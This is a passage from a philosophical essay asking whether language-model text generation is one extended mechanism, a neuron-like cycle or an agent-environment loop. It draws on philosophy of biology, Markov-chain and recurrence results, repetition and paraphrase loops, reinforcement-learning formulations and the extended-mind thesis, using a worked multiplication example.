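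Benjamin Barros replied in 2008 that natural selection is a "two-level, multistage stochastic mechanism". In his example, as Havstad retells it, crabs prey on a population of shore snails and have more success with high-spired shells than with low-spired ones. At the individual level, the mechanism consists of encounters between a crab and a snail, while at the population level, low-spired shells gradually become the norm. This change takes many generations, and Barros treats the selection behind it as a single mechanism.

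Havstad rejects the general claim that natural selection is a mechanism because selection varies too much from case to case. A description that covers snails, finches' beaks and drug-resistant bacteria can mention only selectors, things selected and selective pressure, so it applies equally to someone picking black marbles out of a bowl. She compares selection with respiration, for which mammals use lungs, fish use gills and insects use spiracles. Each has its own mechanism, but nobody has described a mechanism of respiration in general. Her objection would still hold even if selection took only one generation. She accepts mechanistic accounts of particular cases, including whole populations such as the snails.

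Barros and Havstad agree that a process can feed its results back into itself, generation after generation, and still be one mechanism, provided the case is specific enough. This gives useful but limited support for treating an episode as one mechanism, since neither of them was asking about repetition. The term "natural selection" is also ambiguous in the same way as "generation". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, the mathematical models as wholes are supposed to capture Darwin's process, but some philosophers use the term for only one element of it.

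Havstad's objection does apply to careless versions of the view. The network and the sampler are specific things that we can identify in any episode, but "planning", "working out" and "checking" are labels for roles, much like "selector" and "selected". A model might fill these roles in one way when it multiplies and in another when it writes a letter, so the claim that episodes in general have stages is not very informative. It is more informative to claim that this model multiplies by computing two partial products and adding them, because that is specific enough to be wrong.

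Pérez-González and Luque have a different objection to Barros, which applies even more directly here. A mechanism is supposed to explain what happens at one level by means of parts at a lower level. If the components of natural selection are populations, they argue, Barros has described a succession of causes at a single level without identifying the lower-level parts that explain it. A chain of thought read line by line has the same defect, because "The model wrote 27,760, then 2,082, then 29,842" describes only a sequence of texts. To describe a mechanism, the defender has to say what inside the network computes each number and how the network uses the products to compute the sum.

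### Episodes that happen only once

Engineers designed the network and the generation loop, but not the sequence of first product, second product and sum. This is a weak objection to calling the sequence a mechanism. The Stanford entry on mechanisms stresses that mechanisms need not be machines, and evolution produced the ribosome without a designer. Training can likewise produce stages that nobody designed.

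The variety of episodes is harder to deal with. The same prompt can lead to different intermediate steps, or to an answer with no working, and a long episode may never recur. Later definitions of a mechanism allow for this, but it still isn't clear what the mechanism of such an episode would be.

Glennan's distinction between stable and ephemeral mechanisms, which the Stanford entry explains, suggests one reply. A clock is stable because its parts keep roughly the same arrangement and work the same way each time. In an ephemeral mechanism, things interact over time without such a lasting arrangement. Historians, archaeologists and evolutionary biologists study many of these, and Glennan is among those willing to call a sequence that happened only once a mechanism, such as the events that led to the First World War. A generated episode has features of both kinds, because the network is stable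 but the sequence of text it generates may occur only once.

This reply risks making the view trivial, because if every sequence of causes counts as a mechanism, every episode does too. The Stanford entry does exclude sequences of events that merely follow one another in time, so the defender still has to show that the stages interact. A one-off mechanism may also explain a particular 29,842 without letting us predict what the model would do with the same prompt tomorrow. According to Pérez-González and Luque, Barros draws this distinction between explanations that only account for something after it has happened and explanations that also support predictions.

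A better reply looks for regularity across many episodes. In the natural selection dispute, Pérez-González and Luque point out that biologists usually model selection deterministically and bring in chance, as genetic drift, when they consider finite populations. A language model is similar. The weights, the prompt and the sampling rule fix how probable each route is, and chance determines which route a single episode takes. Over thousands of episodes, the share of each route settles close to its probability.

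Suppose we sample 100 episodes from our prompt. In 55, the model splits 86 and reaches 29,842. In 30, it splits 347 and reaches the same answer. In the other 15, it makes a mistake. No route is dominant if we describe the texts token by token, but 85 episodes fit the description "split one number, multiply the parts, add the results". Barros calls a stochastic mechanism biased if it produces its result more than half the time, so this one is biased.

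On a harder multiplication, the model might succeed in only 20 of 100 episodes. According to the Stanford entry, there is no clear reason to allow mechanisms that involve chance but exclude those that usually fail. The entry also describes a requirement proposed by Beate Krickel, called "reverse regularity", that when the phenomenon occurs, the mechanism was typically acting. The mechanism meets this requirement despite its 80 failures if the model reached all 20 correct answers through partial products, but not if half of them appeared with no working.

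Every episode fits the description "the model writes some tokens and stops", but that regularity is as uninformative as Havstad's bowl of marbles. A defender of the one-mechanism view needs a description that holds for most episodes of some kind and also explains how the model does the task. Whether such a description exists is an empirical question, and the answer may differ from task to task.

The biologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that if we could rewind the history of life and let it run again, it would turn out differently. Nobody can try this with evolution, but we can do something close to this with generated text by resampling.

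### Kelly's trajectory level

Regularities across many tokens can take forms other than stages. Kelly's *Compression, Dynamics, and Control in Large Language Models*, a 2026 preprint, proposes a "trajectory level" of explanation, in which generation is a path through a landscape of possible internal states. Some regions may be basins that are easy to enter and hard to leave. A model that has begun to apologise, for example, might go on apologising. Kelly argues that researchers who describe generation as repeated sampling, or as the execution of circuits, cannot even ask whether such a mode is harder to leave than to enter.

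To make the question measurable, Kelly defines an asymmetry coefficient for a mode $M$:

$$A(M, \gamma) = \frac{R_{\text{out}}(\gamma)}{R_{\text{in}}(\gamma)}.$$

An experimenter first trains a probe, a small classifier that estimates from the model's activations how far the model is into the mode. The experimenter then steers the model by adding a vector to its activations during generation, with strength $\gamma$. The resistance $R$ is the size of the smallest vector that pushes the probe's estimate past a threshold within a set number of tokens. If it takes a vector of size 2 to make the model long-winded and one of size 5 to make it brief again, $A$ is 5/2 = 2.5.

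Kelly compares four explanations of why modes persist and derives a different pattern from each:

| Why the mode persists | Predicted $A$ | How the model leaves the mode |
|---|---|---|
| The text so far makes more of the same likely | About 1 | Smoothly |
| Training reinforced entering the mode more than leaving it | Above 1, but only for modes such as refusal that safety training shaped | Smoothly, with more resistance |
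| Each new token in the mode reinforces it | Above 1 | Gradually |
| The mode is a basin in the landscape | Above 1 for neutral modes too | Abruptly, past a threshold |

Only the last pattern would support the trajectory level. Kelly has measured none of this and presents the coefficient as a proposal. The preprint cites some suggestive findings. In one, large models returned to a task while researchers were still steering them away from it, but Kelly concedes that this could just be a return to the model's usual probabilities. The preprint also draws on a mathematical equivalence between attention and a kind of memory network that settles into stable states. As Kelly notes, the equivalence holds within a single forward pass, so it can't show that an episode has basins.

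The definition of resistance also needs work, because it is hard to see how the smallest vector that succeeds can also depend on the strength of the steering. There is also a problem with the result Kelly considers most telling, in which the effort needed to leave a mode depends on how the model got there, even when the contexts match. In an ordinary model, two routes that end in the same text leave the same activations, apart from rounding errors. Any difference in resistance would have to come from differences between the texts, which the simpler explanations can account for, or from activations that the experimenter altered on the way and the cache preserved.

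If the experiments did find basins, we would have a reason to explain behaviour over many tokens at once, and Kelly suggests that the relevant system may be the whole generation loop. But basins wouldn't show that an episode is a mechanism with stages, because a basin has no set-up condition and no finish, and a model could stay in the same basin for part of an episode or for several episodes in a row. Of the current proposals, Kelly's comes closest to a theory of extended generation, but it only partly fits the view defended here.

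### Conversations and threads

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers takes up a similar-sounding question about what we are addressing when we use a chatbot. Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) lists four candidates: the model itself, the hardware running it, a virtual instance of the model, and a thread, which links the successive pieces of computation that serve a conversation. Chalmers argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to a conversation's thread of memory. He calls it a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which leaves open whether it has a genuine mind.

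He draws parallels with the television series *Severance*, in which office workers have an operation that separates their memories of work from their memories of home. Each has one body and two streams of memory. Similarly, one model can serve thousands of conversations at once, and different computers can handle successive replies in the same conversation.

Like those who treat an episode as one mechanism, Chalmers denies that the hardware's schedule determines the unit, and he looks for it in what carries over from one step to the next. But he is asking which thing persists, and a single thing can go through many runs of a mechanism. A person stays the same person while digesting thousands of separate meals. A thread is also usually longer than an episode, since each reply in a conversation is a separate episode, with the user's messages in between. Chalmers could therefore be right about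 the interlocutor whether each reply is one run or hundreds.

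## The view that generation is a cycle, like repeated neural firing

When a nerve cell fires fifty times in a second, each spike is a complete run of the same mechanism rather than a stage in one long one. The spikes are still connected, because each ends by returning the cell to a state from which it can fire again. Generation might be organised in the same way. After each token, the same network is ready to turn a text into a probability distribution over the next token, and the rounds continue until a stopping rule ends the process.

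The argument for taking cycles seriously comes from the philosophy of biology and concerns living things, so applying it to language models is a reconstruction.

### Mechanisms that don't run from start to finish

Many machines wait for the right conditions, carry out a fixed sequence of steps and stop. Bechtel and Abrahamsen, in *Thinking Dynamically About Biological Mechanisms*, call such machines reactive, and argue that biologists and philosophers have too often modelled living systems on them. Organisms are active by default, and keeping themselves going requires parts that feed back on one another.

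*Mechanism and Biological Explanation* (Bechtel, 2011) illustrates the difference with a mechanical duck that the engineer Jacques de Vaucanson built in the eighteenth century. The duck could drink, eat and excrete, but its energy came from weights that Vaucanson and his assistants set. A real duck gets its energy from food and uses it to rebuild its own tissue, including the tissue that does the rebuilding. A straight sequence of steps can't do this, because something outside the sequence would have to maintain the first step.

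Biochemists often arrived at cycles only after sequences had failed. In 1920, Thunberg tried to work out how cells break down food and traced a chain of reactions from succinic acid to acetic acid. He could not continue the chain, because removing two more hydrogen atoms would not give any known compound. He proposed that two molecules of acetic acid combine to form succinic acid, turning the chain into a loop. His details were wrong, but in 1937 Krebs and Johnson found an arrangement that worked. In the Krebs cycle, oxaloacetic acid from the previous round combines with a compound derived from food to make citric acid, which further reactions turn back into oxaloacetic acid.

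Bechtel acknowledges that Machamer and colleagues allowed for cycles in their account of mechanisms, but he complains that they never developed an example or asked what difference cycles make. One difference is that we can no longer tell from a list of steps how the mechanism will behave. Bechtel and Abrahamsen describe Brian Goodwin's 1965 model, in which a gene's product eventually represses the gene. Goodwin concluded from simulations that the concentrations would keep rising and falling if repression took two or three molecules acting together. Later simulations showed that more than nine were needed. The diagram of the mechanism is the same in either case, so only a calculation can show whether the concentrations oscillate.

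A language model is reactive by this standard, since it does nothing until someone supplies a prompt. It also doesn't repair itself, so the main reason organisms need cycles doesn't apply to it. But Bechtel doesn't restrict cyclic organisation to biology. He also mentions fires and storms, and allows for engineered systems.

### From one spike to a rhythm

At rest, the inside of a typical nerve cell is about 70 millivolts negative relative to the outside. Signals from other cells push this voltage up or down. If it rises to a threshold, often around −55 millivolts, enough sodium channels open that the sodium flowing in raises the voltage further, which opens more channels. Within about a millisecond the voltage rises above zero.

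The sodium channels then inactivate, potassium channels open, and potassium flows out until the voltage has fallen back, usually to slightly below its resting level. For a short time, called the refractory period, the cell can't fire at all, because the sodium channels need time at a low voltage to recover. For a little longer, it fires only in response to an unusually strong signal. After a few more milliseconds, the voltage and the channels are back where they started.

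This mechanism starts at the threshold and finishes at rest, so it fits the definition from Machamer and colleagues well, but it doesn't explain why the cell fires again. One cell may fire repeatedly because its neighbours keep stimulating it. Another may be a pacemaker, in which the low voltage after a spike opens channels that let positive charge leak in until the cell reaches the threshold without any outside signal. According to Bechtel, the neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás showed that many neurons can fire spontaneously. A stimulated cell and a pacemaker could produce identical spikes, but their rhythms would have different mechanisms because different processes link one spike to the next.

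The mechanism is larger still when many cells share a rhythm. Bechtel and Abrahamsen report that the neurons behind daily rhythms in mammals keep noticeably different time when researchers separate them in a dish. An explanation of their shared rhythm therefore has to include the connections between them.

If a forward pass is like a spike, the sampler and the rule that appends each token to the text link one pass to the next. The network is then like a cell in a laboratory with a device that detects each spike and stimulates the cell again. It differs from a pacemaker because it doesn't start its own next pass, and from a cell that only responds to its neighbours because its next input contains its own last output. A researcher can ignore the device when studying a single spike, but not when studying the rhythm, which wouldn't exist without it.

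### What each round restores

Each round of a cycle has to restore only the conditions that the next round depends on. The Krebs cycle regenerates oxaloacetic acid, but it uses up compounds from food and releases carbon dioxide. A spike lets a little sodium into the cell and a little potassium out. The refractory period doesn't undo this, and the cell relies on molecular pumps to move the ions back.

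After a forward pass, the weights are unchanged and the next input is again a text, but the text is one token longer. Nothing in the loop removes the extra token the way a pump removes sodium from a neuron after it fires. Because each pass depends on the whole text, the text's growth is why later passes can do different work from earlier ones, so it is not a by-product like carbon dioxide. In the multiplication, for example, the thirteenth pass can add the two products only because earlier passes wrote them into the text.

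The same process can look cyclic or linear depending on which part of it we follow. Bechtel's *Organization and Biological Mechanisms* gives the example of fermentation, which biochemists usually draw as a straight line from glucose to alcohol. A helper molecule called NAD+ appears at the side of the diagram. An early reaction converts it into another form and a later one converts it back, so following the NAD+ reveals a cycle. Generation likewise looks linear if we follow the text but cyclic if we follow the network.

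In protein synthesis too, the ribosome is ready for another amino acid after each one it adds, while the chain keeps getting longer. So generation can be both a cycle and one mechanism with stages. But because the text grows, each round of generation begins from a different state than the last.

### A fixed context window

A defender of the stricter claim can point out that the text can't grow forever, because models have a context window, a maximum number of tokens they can take as input. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, assume that once the window is full, each new token replaces the oldest. The number of possible contexts is then finite, and the model can return to one it has already had.

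This makes generation a Markov chain, a random process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. The states are all the texts that fit in the window. If there are only two tokens, 0 and 1, and the window holds three, there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. The six states with fewer than three tokens are transient, meaning the chain leaves them and never returns. The eight full windows can recur. From 011, for example, the model might write 0, 1 and 1, changing the window to 110, then 101, then back to 011.

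Zekri and colleagues prove that such a chain settles into a single long-run distribution $\pi$ whatever the prompt was. Let $(Q^n)_{ij}$ be the probability that a model starting with context $i$ has context $j$ after $n$ tokens, let $K$ be the size of the window, and let $\varepsilon$ be the smallest probability of getting from any full window to any other in $K$ steps. Then, for $n$ of at least $K$,

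$$\left| (Q^n)_{ij} - \pi_j \right| \le (1 - 2\varepsilon)^{\lfloor n/K \rfloor - 1}.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, the right-hand side doesn't fall to 1% until the model has written about 2.3 million windows' worth of text. This is only an upper bound, so the chain may converge faster. In a toy model with a window of three tokens, the speed of convergence depended heavily on the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. The chain converged after 30 steps at a temperature of 2 and after 300 at a temperature of 1, but had not converged after a million steps at 0.2.

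The mathematics is sound, but it does little to support the cycle view. Most episodes end long before the window is full, so all their contexts are transient. The multiplication ends at eighteen tokens, while current models can often take in hundreds of thousands. Returning to a state by chance also differs from restoring it. If we shuffle a pack of cards for long enough, every order will come up again, but no shuffle puts the cards back into an order required for the next shuffle.

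The assumption about deleting old tokens is also open to question. Oren, Hassid and colleagues (2024) argue in *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* that although developers train these models with a fixed context length, the models drop nothing from memory and can process as many tokens as the hardware has room for.

A chain with a sliding window must eventually repeat itself if the sampler always picks the most probable token. Each window then has only one possible successor, and because there are finitely many windows, the model must eventually return to an earlier one and repeat the same loop forever. This could take astronomically many tokens in principle, but real models often start repeating themselves within a few hundred.

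### Recurrence and autoregression

Today's language models are built on transformers, but the standard networks for text were previously recurrent. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and passes its hidden state from each step to the next. Autoregressive generation can seem to restore this loop by feeding each generated token back into the model as input.

Zhang, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2024), in *Autoregressive + Chain of Thought ≃ Recurrent*, explain why the two loops are different. Let $h_t$ be the hidden state at step $t$ and $o_t$ the token that the model produces from it. In a recurrent network, each state comes from earlier states, while in an autoregressive one it comes from earlier tokens:

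$$h_t = g(h_{t-1}, \ldots, h_{t-k}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad h_t = g(o_{t-1}, \ldots, o_{t-k}).$$

A token usually contains much less information than the state that produced it. In the Fibonacci sequence, each number is the sum of the previous two, so if we have kept 377 and 610, we can add them to get 987. But if we have recorded only whether each number is greater than 1,000, we have "no" and "no", and we can't work out the next number without starting the sequence again from the beginning.

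A chain of thought reduces this loss because the model writes down the numbers themselves. Zhang and colleagues therefore regard it as an approximation to recurrence. They argue that it also gets around the limit that network depth sets on a single pass. Following a chess game of $n$ moves, for instance, requires $n$ successive updates to the board, since each position depends on the one before. A model can do this for arbitrarily long games if it writes down each position, but not in a single forward pass.

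Oren and colleagues reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that transformers already are a kind of recurrent network. They treat the keys and values from earlier positions as the state. If $x_t^l$ is the input to layer $l$ at position $t$, and $H_t^l$ contains that layer's keys and values so far, the layer computes

$$x_t^{l+1},\, H_t^l = f(x_t^l,\, H_{t-1}^l).$$

This has the form of a recurrent network, except that the state gains a row with every token. They also tried capping the state by discarding the token with the lowest attention score whenever it was full. With an eighth of the full state, the model predicted the text of whole books almost as well. The cap affected story writing more. When the state could hold 256 tokens instead of 4,096, a GPT-4 judge preferred the full model's story in 47% of comparisons, but only 6% when it could hold 1,024. A capped state returns to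 the same size after each round, but its contents still change.

The two papers are compatible because they mean different things by "recurrent". A transformer has a state that later positions use, as Oren and colleagues say. But at each layer, a new position can only use what lower layers computed at earlier positions. Results can therefore move up through the network as the text gets longer, but not back down. A result from the top layer can reach the bottom layer only after the sampler turns it into a token. In an ordinary recurrent network, by contrast, a layer's result feeds into the same layer at the next step, so the chain of computation can grow with every token. If generation is a cycle in which the end of one round feeds the start of the next, the sampler completes the cycle, which therefore belongs to the whole system rather than to the network alone.

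Writers on machine consciousness disagree about this loop. Recurrent processing theory holds that consciousness requires signals to return from later stages of processing to earlier ones, as they do in the visual parts of the brain. Chalmers (2023), in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, counts the lack of such processing among the main objections to consciousness in current models, though he allows that feeding outputs back in as inputs gives them a weak form of recurrence. No signal returns from later layers to earlier ones within a forward pass, so the system has a return route only if one counts the step that feeds each token back in. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, attribute much of the wider disagreement about AI consciousness to which level of description each theory treats as critical. Their illustrative estimates for current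 language models run from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on the level chosen and how one reads the evidence.

### Repetition loops

Language models sometimes write the same phrase over and over. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) studied this in Pythia, a family of small research models. They cut 16,000 sentences off after 50 characters each and let the model continue, always choosing the most probable token. The model fell into a repeating sequence in 82% of cases. It also grew more confident with each repetition, so loops tend to continue once they start.

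A common explanation involves induction heads, attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and make whatever followed it more likely. This is often useful. In the multiplication, an induction head could help the model write "×" after the second 347, because "×" followed the first. But once a phrase has appeared twice, the same copying can produce it a third time, and each repetition adds another example to copy.

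The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*, claimed that induction heads dominate the output during repetition and crowd out other heads, but one of them withdrew the paper in December 2025. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) reports units whose activity correlates with repetition. Their distribution across layers partly matched that of induction heads in Gemma-2B, but did not match it strongly in Pythia or LLaMA.

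Mahaut and Franzon compared loops that arose naturally with loops they induced by showing the model the same phrase twice. Two attention heads contributed to both, but in the natural loops they peaked only at the second repetition. This may be because the loop starts in some other way and triggers the copying once the text contains two copies. Other heads contributed to only one kind of loop, and in the natural loops many heads each contributed a little. Mahaut and Franzon conclude that several mechanisms can produce the same repetition. The source of the tendency to repeat is also unsettled. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) contrasts explanations based on repetitive training data with ones based on the trained network, and notes that nobody has compared them across a broad set of independently trained models.

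Repetition loops are the best case for the comparison with neural firing, because the end of each round restores the conditions the next one depends on. The text gets longer, but the extra copy only makes another copy more likely. A round is one full repetition of the phrase, though, not one forward pass. A twelve-token phrase takes twelve passes, each writing a different token, before the conditions recur. The sampler is also part of the explanation, since methods that sometimes choose less probable tokens reduce repetition without changing the network. But these loops occur in text that has gone wrong, whereas the multiplication never returns to an earlier state and would fail if it did.

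### Paraphrases that alternate

A different kind of loop appears when a model keeps rewriting its own text. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences and then paraphrase their own output, for fifteen rounds in all. The wording tended to alternate between two versions, so that each paraphrase resembled the one from two rounds earlier, rather than drifting further and further from the original.

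They measured this by comparing each text with the one from two rounds earlier and calculating the share of characters they would have to edit to turn one into the other. The score is 1 minus the average share, so a score of 1 means that every text matches the one two rounds before. Llama 3 70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5 7B 0.86. A text that never changed would also score 1, so the score alone doesn't prove alternation. A comparison of every round with every other is better evidence, because it shows that the odd-numbered rounds resemble one another and so do the even-numbered ones.

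Wang and colleagues explain the pattern partly by the fact that paraphrasing is reversible: if B is a paraphrase of A, then A is a paraphrase of B. Reversibility allows the model to return to A but doesn't explain why it picks A again from so many alternatives, which they attribute to a preference for certain wordings that grows stronger with each round. The software may have strengthened this effect by passing on only the most probable of ten candidates each time. On paragraphs, the score ranged from 0.65 to 0.87 across paraphrasing and four other reversible tasks. It was highest for translating back and forth between two languages, a task that guarantees some alternation.

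The conditions recur more fully here than in ordinary generation. Every round starts with an instruction and a text, and their length stays roughly the same from round to round because the earlier versions are no longer in the context. But each round takes many forward passes, and the cycle takes two rounds. The alternation continued even when Wang and colleagues switched among four models from round to round, so an account of one model's circuits would not fully explain it.

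## The view that generation is a loop between an agent and its environment

When four models took turns paraphrasing one another's output, each responded to the text from the previous round. Engineers who train language models describe ordinary generation similarly, with the model as an agent that acts on its environment and then responds to the result. This is the only one of the four answers with a standard mathematical formulation, though researchers adopted it to train models, not to decide whether generation is one extended mechanism or many runs of the same one.

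### Generation as a decision process

The loop between agent and environment comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. The field's basic model is the Markov decision process. At each step, an agent observes a state and picks an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. The probabilities of the reward and new state depend only on the current state and the action.

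Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, match each of these elements to a part of text generation. If $x$ is the prompt and $y_1, y_2, \ldots$ are the tokens the model writes, then

$$S_t = (x, y_{1:t-1}), \qquad A_t = y_t, \qquad S_{t+1} = (x, y_{1:t}).$$

The state $S_t$ is the prompt plus the text generated so far, the action $A_t$ is the next token, and the next state is the current one with that token appended. The agent's policy, its rule for picking actions, is the model's distribution over next tokens. In *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) describe the end of an episode as an absorbing terminal state, which the agent never leaves.

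The reward usually arrives only at the end. *Hista and Numca* (2026) writes it as

$$R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) = \begin{cases} r(s_{t+1}) & \text{if } s_{t+1} \text{ is terminal,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In the multiplication, the first state is the four-token prompt "347 × 86 =". The first action, writing 347, leads to a state of five tokens. The fifth action, writing 27,760, receives no reward, although the answer depends on it. The thirteenth action is writing 29,842, and the fourteenth, writing the end-of-sequence token, leads to the terminal state. If a checking program gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the episode's total reward is 1.

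Apart from the reward, the mathematics adds little to Levy and colleagues' update rule, but it does assign each part of the loop to either the agent or the environment. Appending a token is deterministic, so all the randomness lies in the policy, as Yang and colleagues point out. The sampler therefore belongs to the agent. Ayonrinde and Jaburi instead draw the model's boundary between the network and the sampler.

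The formulation also doesn't settle what counts as one action, so anyone who describes generation as a loop still has to specify what one pass through it is. *CPGD* (2025) distinguishes a token-level process, in which every token is an action, from a response-level process, in which the whole response is one action. Our multiplication therefore contains either fourteen actions or one. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), the model first writes a chain of thought and then an action, such as a tool call, and only the action goes to the environment. If we treat the answer to our multiplication as the action, the two products are not sent to the environment.

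### Where the agent ends

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment, as a general rule. The boundary between agent and environment often falls inside the body. A robot's motors and sensors usually count as environment, and so do a person's muscles.

By this rule, a token is an action when the agent chooses it and part of the environment afterwards. Before the fifth choice in the multiplication, the agent can write any token in the vocabulary. Once it has written 27,760, it cannot delete the number in ordinary generation. It can write a correction later, but the original number stays in the model's input. The prompt is part of the environment from the start because the agent did not choose it.

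This depends on how the software works. Gupta (2024) suggests in *The Agent-Environment Boundary* that the distinction between actions and observations can shift as an agent gains control over its environment. If the software let the model go back and overwrite 27,760, the model would control the earlier text, and there would be less reason to treat that text as part of the environment.

Applied strictly, the rule leaves little in the agent except the computation for the newest position. Because of causal masking, the model can't revise the cached keys and values for earlier positions any more than it can revise the tokens. If the text is outside the agent because the model can't revise it, the cache is outside too.

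Sutton and Barto probably wouldn't insist on this. They allow states to include memories and actions to affect only what an agent thinks about. They also say that the boundary can lie in different places for different purposes, so one agent's high-level decisions may be part of the state that a lower-level agent faces. In the multiplication, a high-level agent could decide to split 86 while a lower-level one chooses each token. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) also notes that researchers can formulate the same problem in different ways, often by moving a pre-processing step across the boundary. Estimates of future reward depend on where the boundary lies. But if researchers may place it wherever it helps, the boundary alone can't show where one mechanism stops and another starts.

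### An environment that only appends

Xu and colleagues argue that language models break the usual division between agent and environment. In most reinforcement learning, the agent has to act to find out what its environment will do. A language model can generate a complete continuation of any prompt by itself, so it both simulates its environment and acts in it.

They go further and derive the reward from the model too. The reward for a token is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it,

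$$\mathcal{R}_\phi(s,a) = \log \pi_\phi(a \mid s),$$

where $\phi$ stands for the model's weights. A token with a probability of 0.9 earns about −0.1, and one with a probability of 0.01 earns about −4.6. Training the model then changes the reward as well as the policy, whereas the reward normally lies outside the agent's control.

The point about rewards matters for training, but the weights don't change during an episode. Sutton and Barto partly answer the point about simulation by defining the boundary as the limit of the agent's control, not of its knowledge. Someone can know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still have to solve it. But turning an imaginary cube leaves the real one unchanged, whereas a simulated continuation is already a text that the software can keep, so with no tools and no user, it differs from a real continuation only in whether somebody keeps it.

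A related worry is that an environment that only appends the agent's last token is too passive to count as an environment. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, develop this into a criticism of how developers train reasoning models. They argue that the standard formulation reduces to a simpler problem called a contextual bandit, in which the agent sees a situation, chooses an action and receives a reward, and its choice doesn't affect the situations it faces later. On this reading, the prompt is the situation and the complete response is the action. Writing the tokens only assembles that action and doesn't change any separate world.

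Samineni and colleagues' argument assumes that each state is just a record of the agent's own actions and that training spreads the final reward evenly over all the tokens. They focus on GRPO, a common training method that samples a group of responses to the same question and scores each one by how far its reward is above or below the group's average, divided by the standard deviation. If half the responses are right, every token in a right response scores +1 and every token in a wrong one scores −1. In the multiplication, the semicolons get as much credit as 27,760. They show that under these assumptions GRPO closely resembles repeatedly fine-tuning the model on its own responses, weighted by whether they were right. The simpler method performed comparably in experiments on mathematical problems.

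*One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) also concludes that training a model on human feedback is a bandit problem, in which an action does not affect the next state. That is true if the action is a whole response, but not if it is a single token, since changing the fifth token of the multiplication changes the input to every later pass. Spreading credit evenly is also a choice about training, and Yang and colleagues describe reward models that instead score the individual steps of a solution. So the criticism shows that some training methods ignore the order of events within an episode, but not that the order is irrelevant to how the model reaches its answer. If anything, treating the whole response as a single action is more consistent with the view that an episode is one run.

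The worry about passivity is still fair when the model writes alone, but it is much weaker once something else writes into the context. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) describes WebShop, a shopping task in which the model reads a web page and writes a command to search or click a button, and the environment returns the next page. The model sees only that page, not the full state of the shop. Its commands don't determine what the page will contain, so the environment contributes information that the model did not.

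Even our multiplication can have such an environment. Suppose the model requests 347 × 80, and a calculator puts 27,760 into the text. The model's next-token distribution no longer explains where that number came from. If a faulty calculator returned 27,670, we would have to look at the calculator to explain the mistake. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) similarly distinguishes a single-step decision process, in which a model writes one response to one prompt, from a multi-step process, in which it acts repeatedly and accumulates tool results, user messages and other feedback.

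The environment may also be a language model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes systems that use language models to choose the actions, produce the next state and assign the reward. In such a system, "agent" and "environment" are names for roles, and the same network could fill both.

### The notebook and the coupled system

People also write things down and respond to what they have written. Clark and Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that such external aids can be part of a person's thinking, and one of their examples is long multiplication with pen and paper. They proposed that a process in the outside world counts as cognitive if it would count as cognitive in the head.

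Clark and Chalmers support this with research on the game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes together. Turning a shape on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while turning it in the mind takes about 1,000. Players often turn shapes on the screen to find out whether they will fit, not only to put them in place. They conclude that the player and the screen form a coupled system, in which each affects the other and both help to produce the behaviour.

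Clark and Chalmers's best-known example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes what he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up its address in the notebook and goes there. They argue that he believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as someone with an ordinary memory believes it before recalling it. They list four features that make the case convincing. Otto consults the notebook constantly, he can use it without difficulty, he automatically trusts what it says, and he consciously endorsed each entry at some point in the past. They are unsure whether the fourth is necessary.

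The text in a language model's context has the first feature to a greater degree than Otto's notebook, because every forward pass depends on it. It mostly has the second, since attention gives each new position access to the earlier ones. The third is less certain, because a model can write a wrong product and then correct it. The fourth raises the question of whether the model is conscious, and even a weaker kind of endorsement is doubtful, because the sampler may have drawn a token to which the model gave a low probability, or a user may have written the text. The comparison is therefore closer for memory than for belief, and a model's written products can serve as a notebook even if the model has no beliefs.

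Clark and Chalmers also give reasons to doubt the loop view. When a Scrabble player shuffles letter tiles to find a word, we could explain the resulting move as a long series of actions on the tiles and inputs from them. They regard this as needlessly complex, and say that the shuffling is part of thought rather than action. By the same reasoning, describing the multiplication as fourteen actions and fourteen observations would obscure a single process that includes the text. They also mention Herbert Simon's opposite suggestion, that a person's own memory is an external environment which the mind searches. They suspect this would leave a mind too small for most people's tastes, and an agent without its cache would be too small in the same way.

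Text that is outside the network can still be part of the mechanism. Zednik (2011) allows for this in *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation*, where he treats an agent and its environment as two parts of one extended mechanism. His main example is a computer simulation by Randall Beer, in which an agent with a network of fourteen artificial neurons moves left and right beneath a falling object and has to catch circles and avoid diamonds. The agent moves from side to side several times before it settles under the object or away from it, and Beer wanted to explain this scanning.

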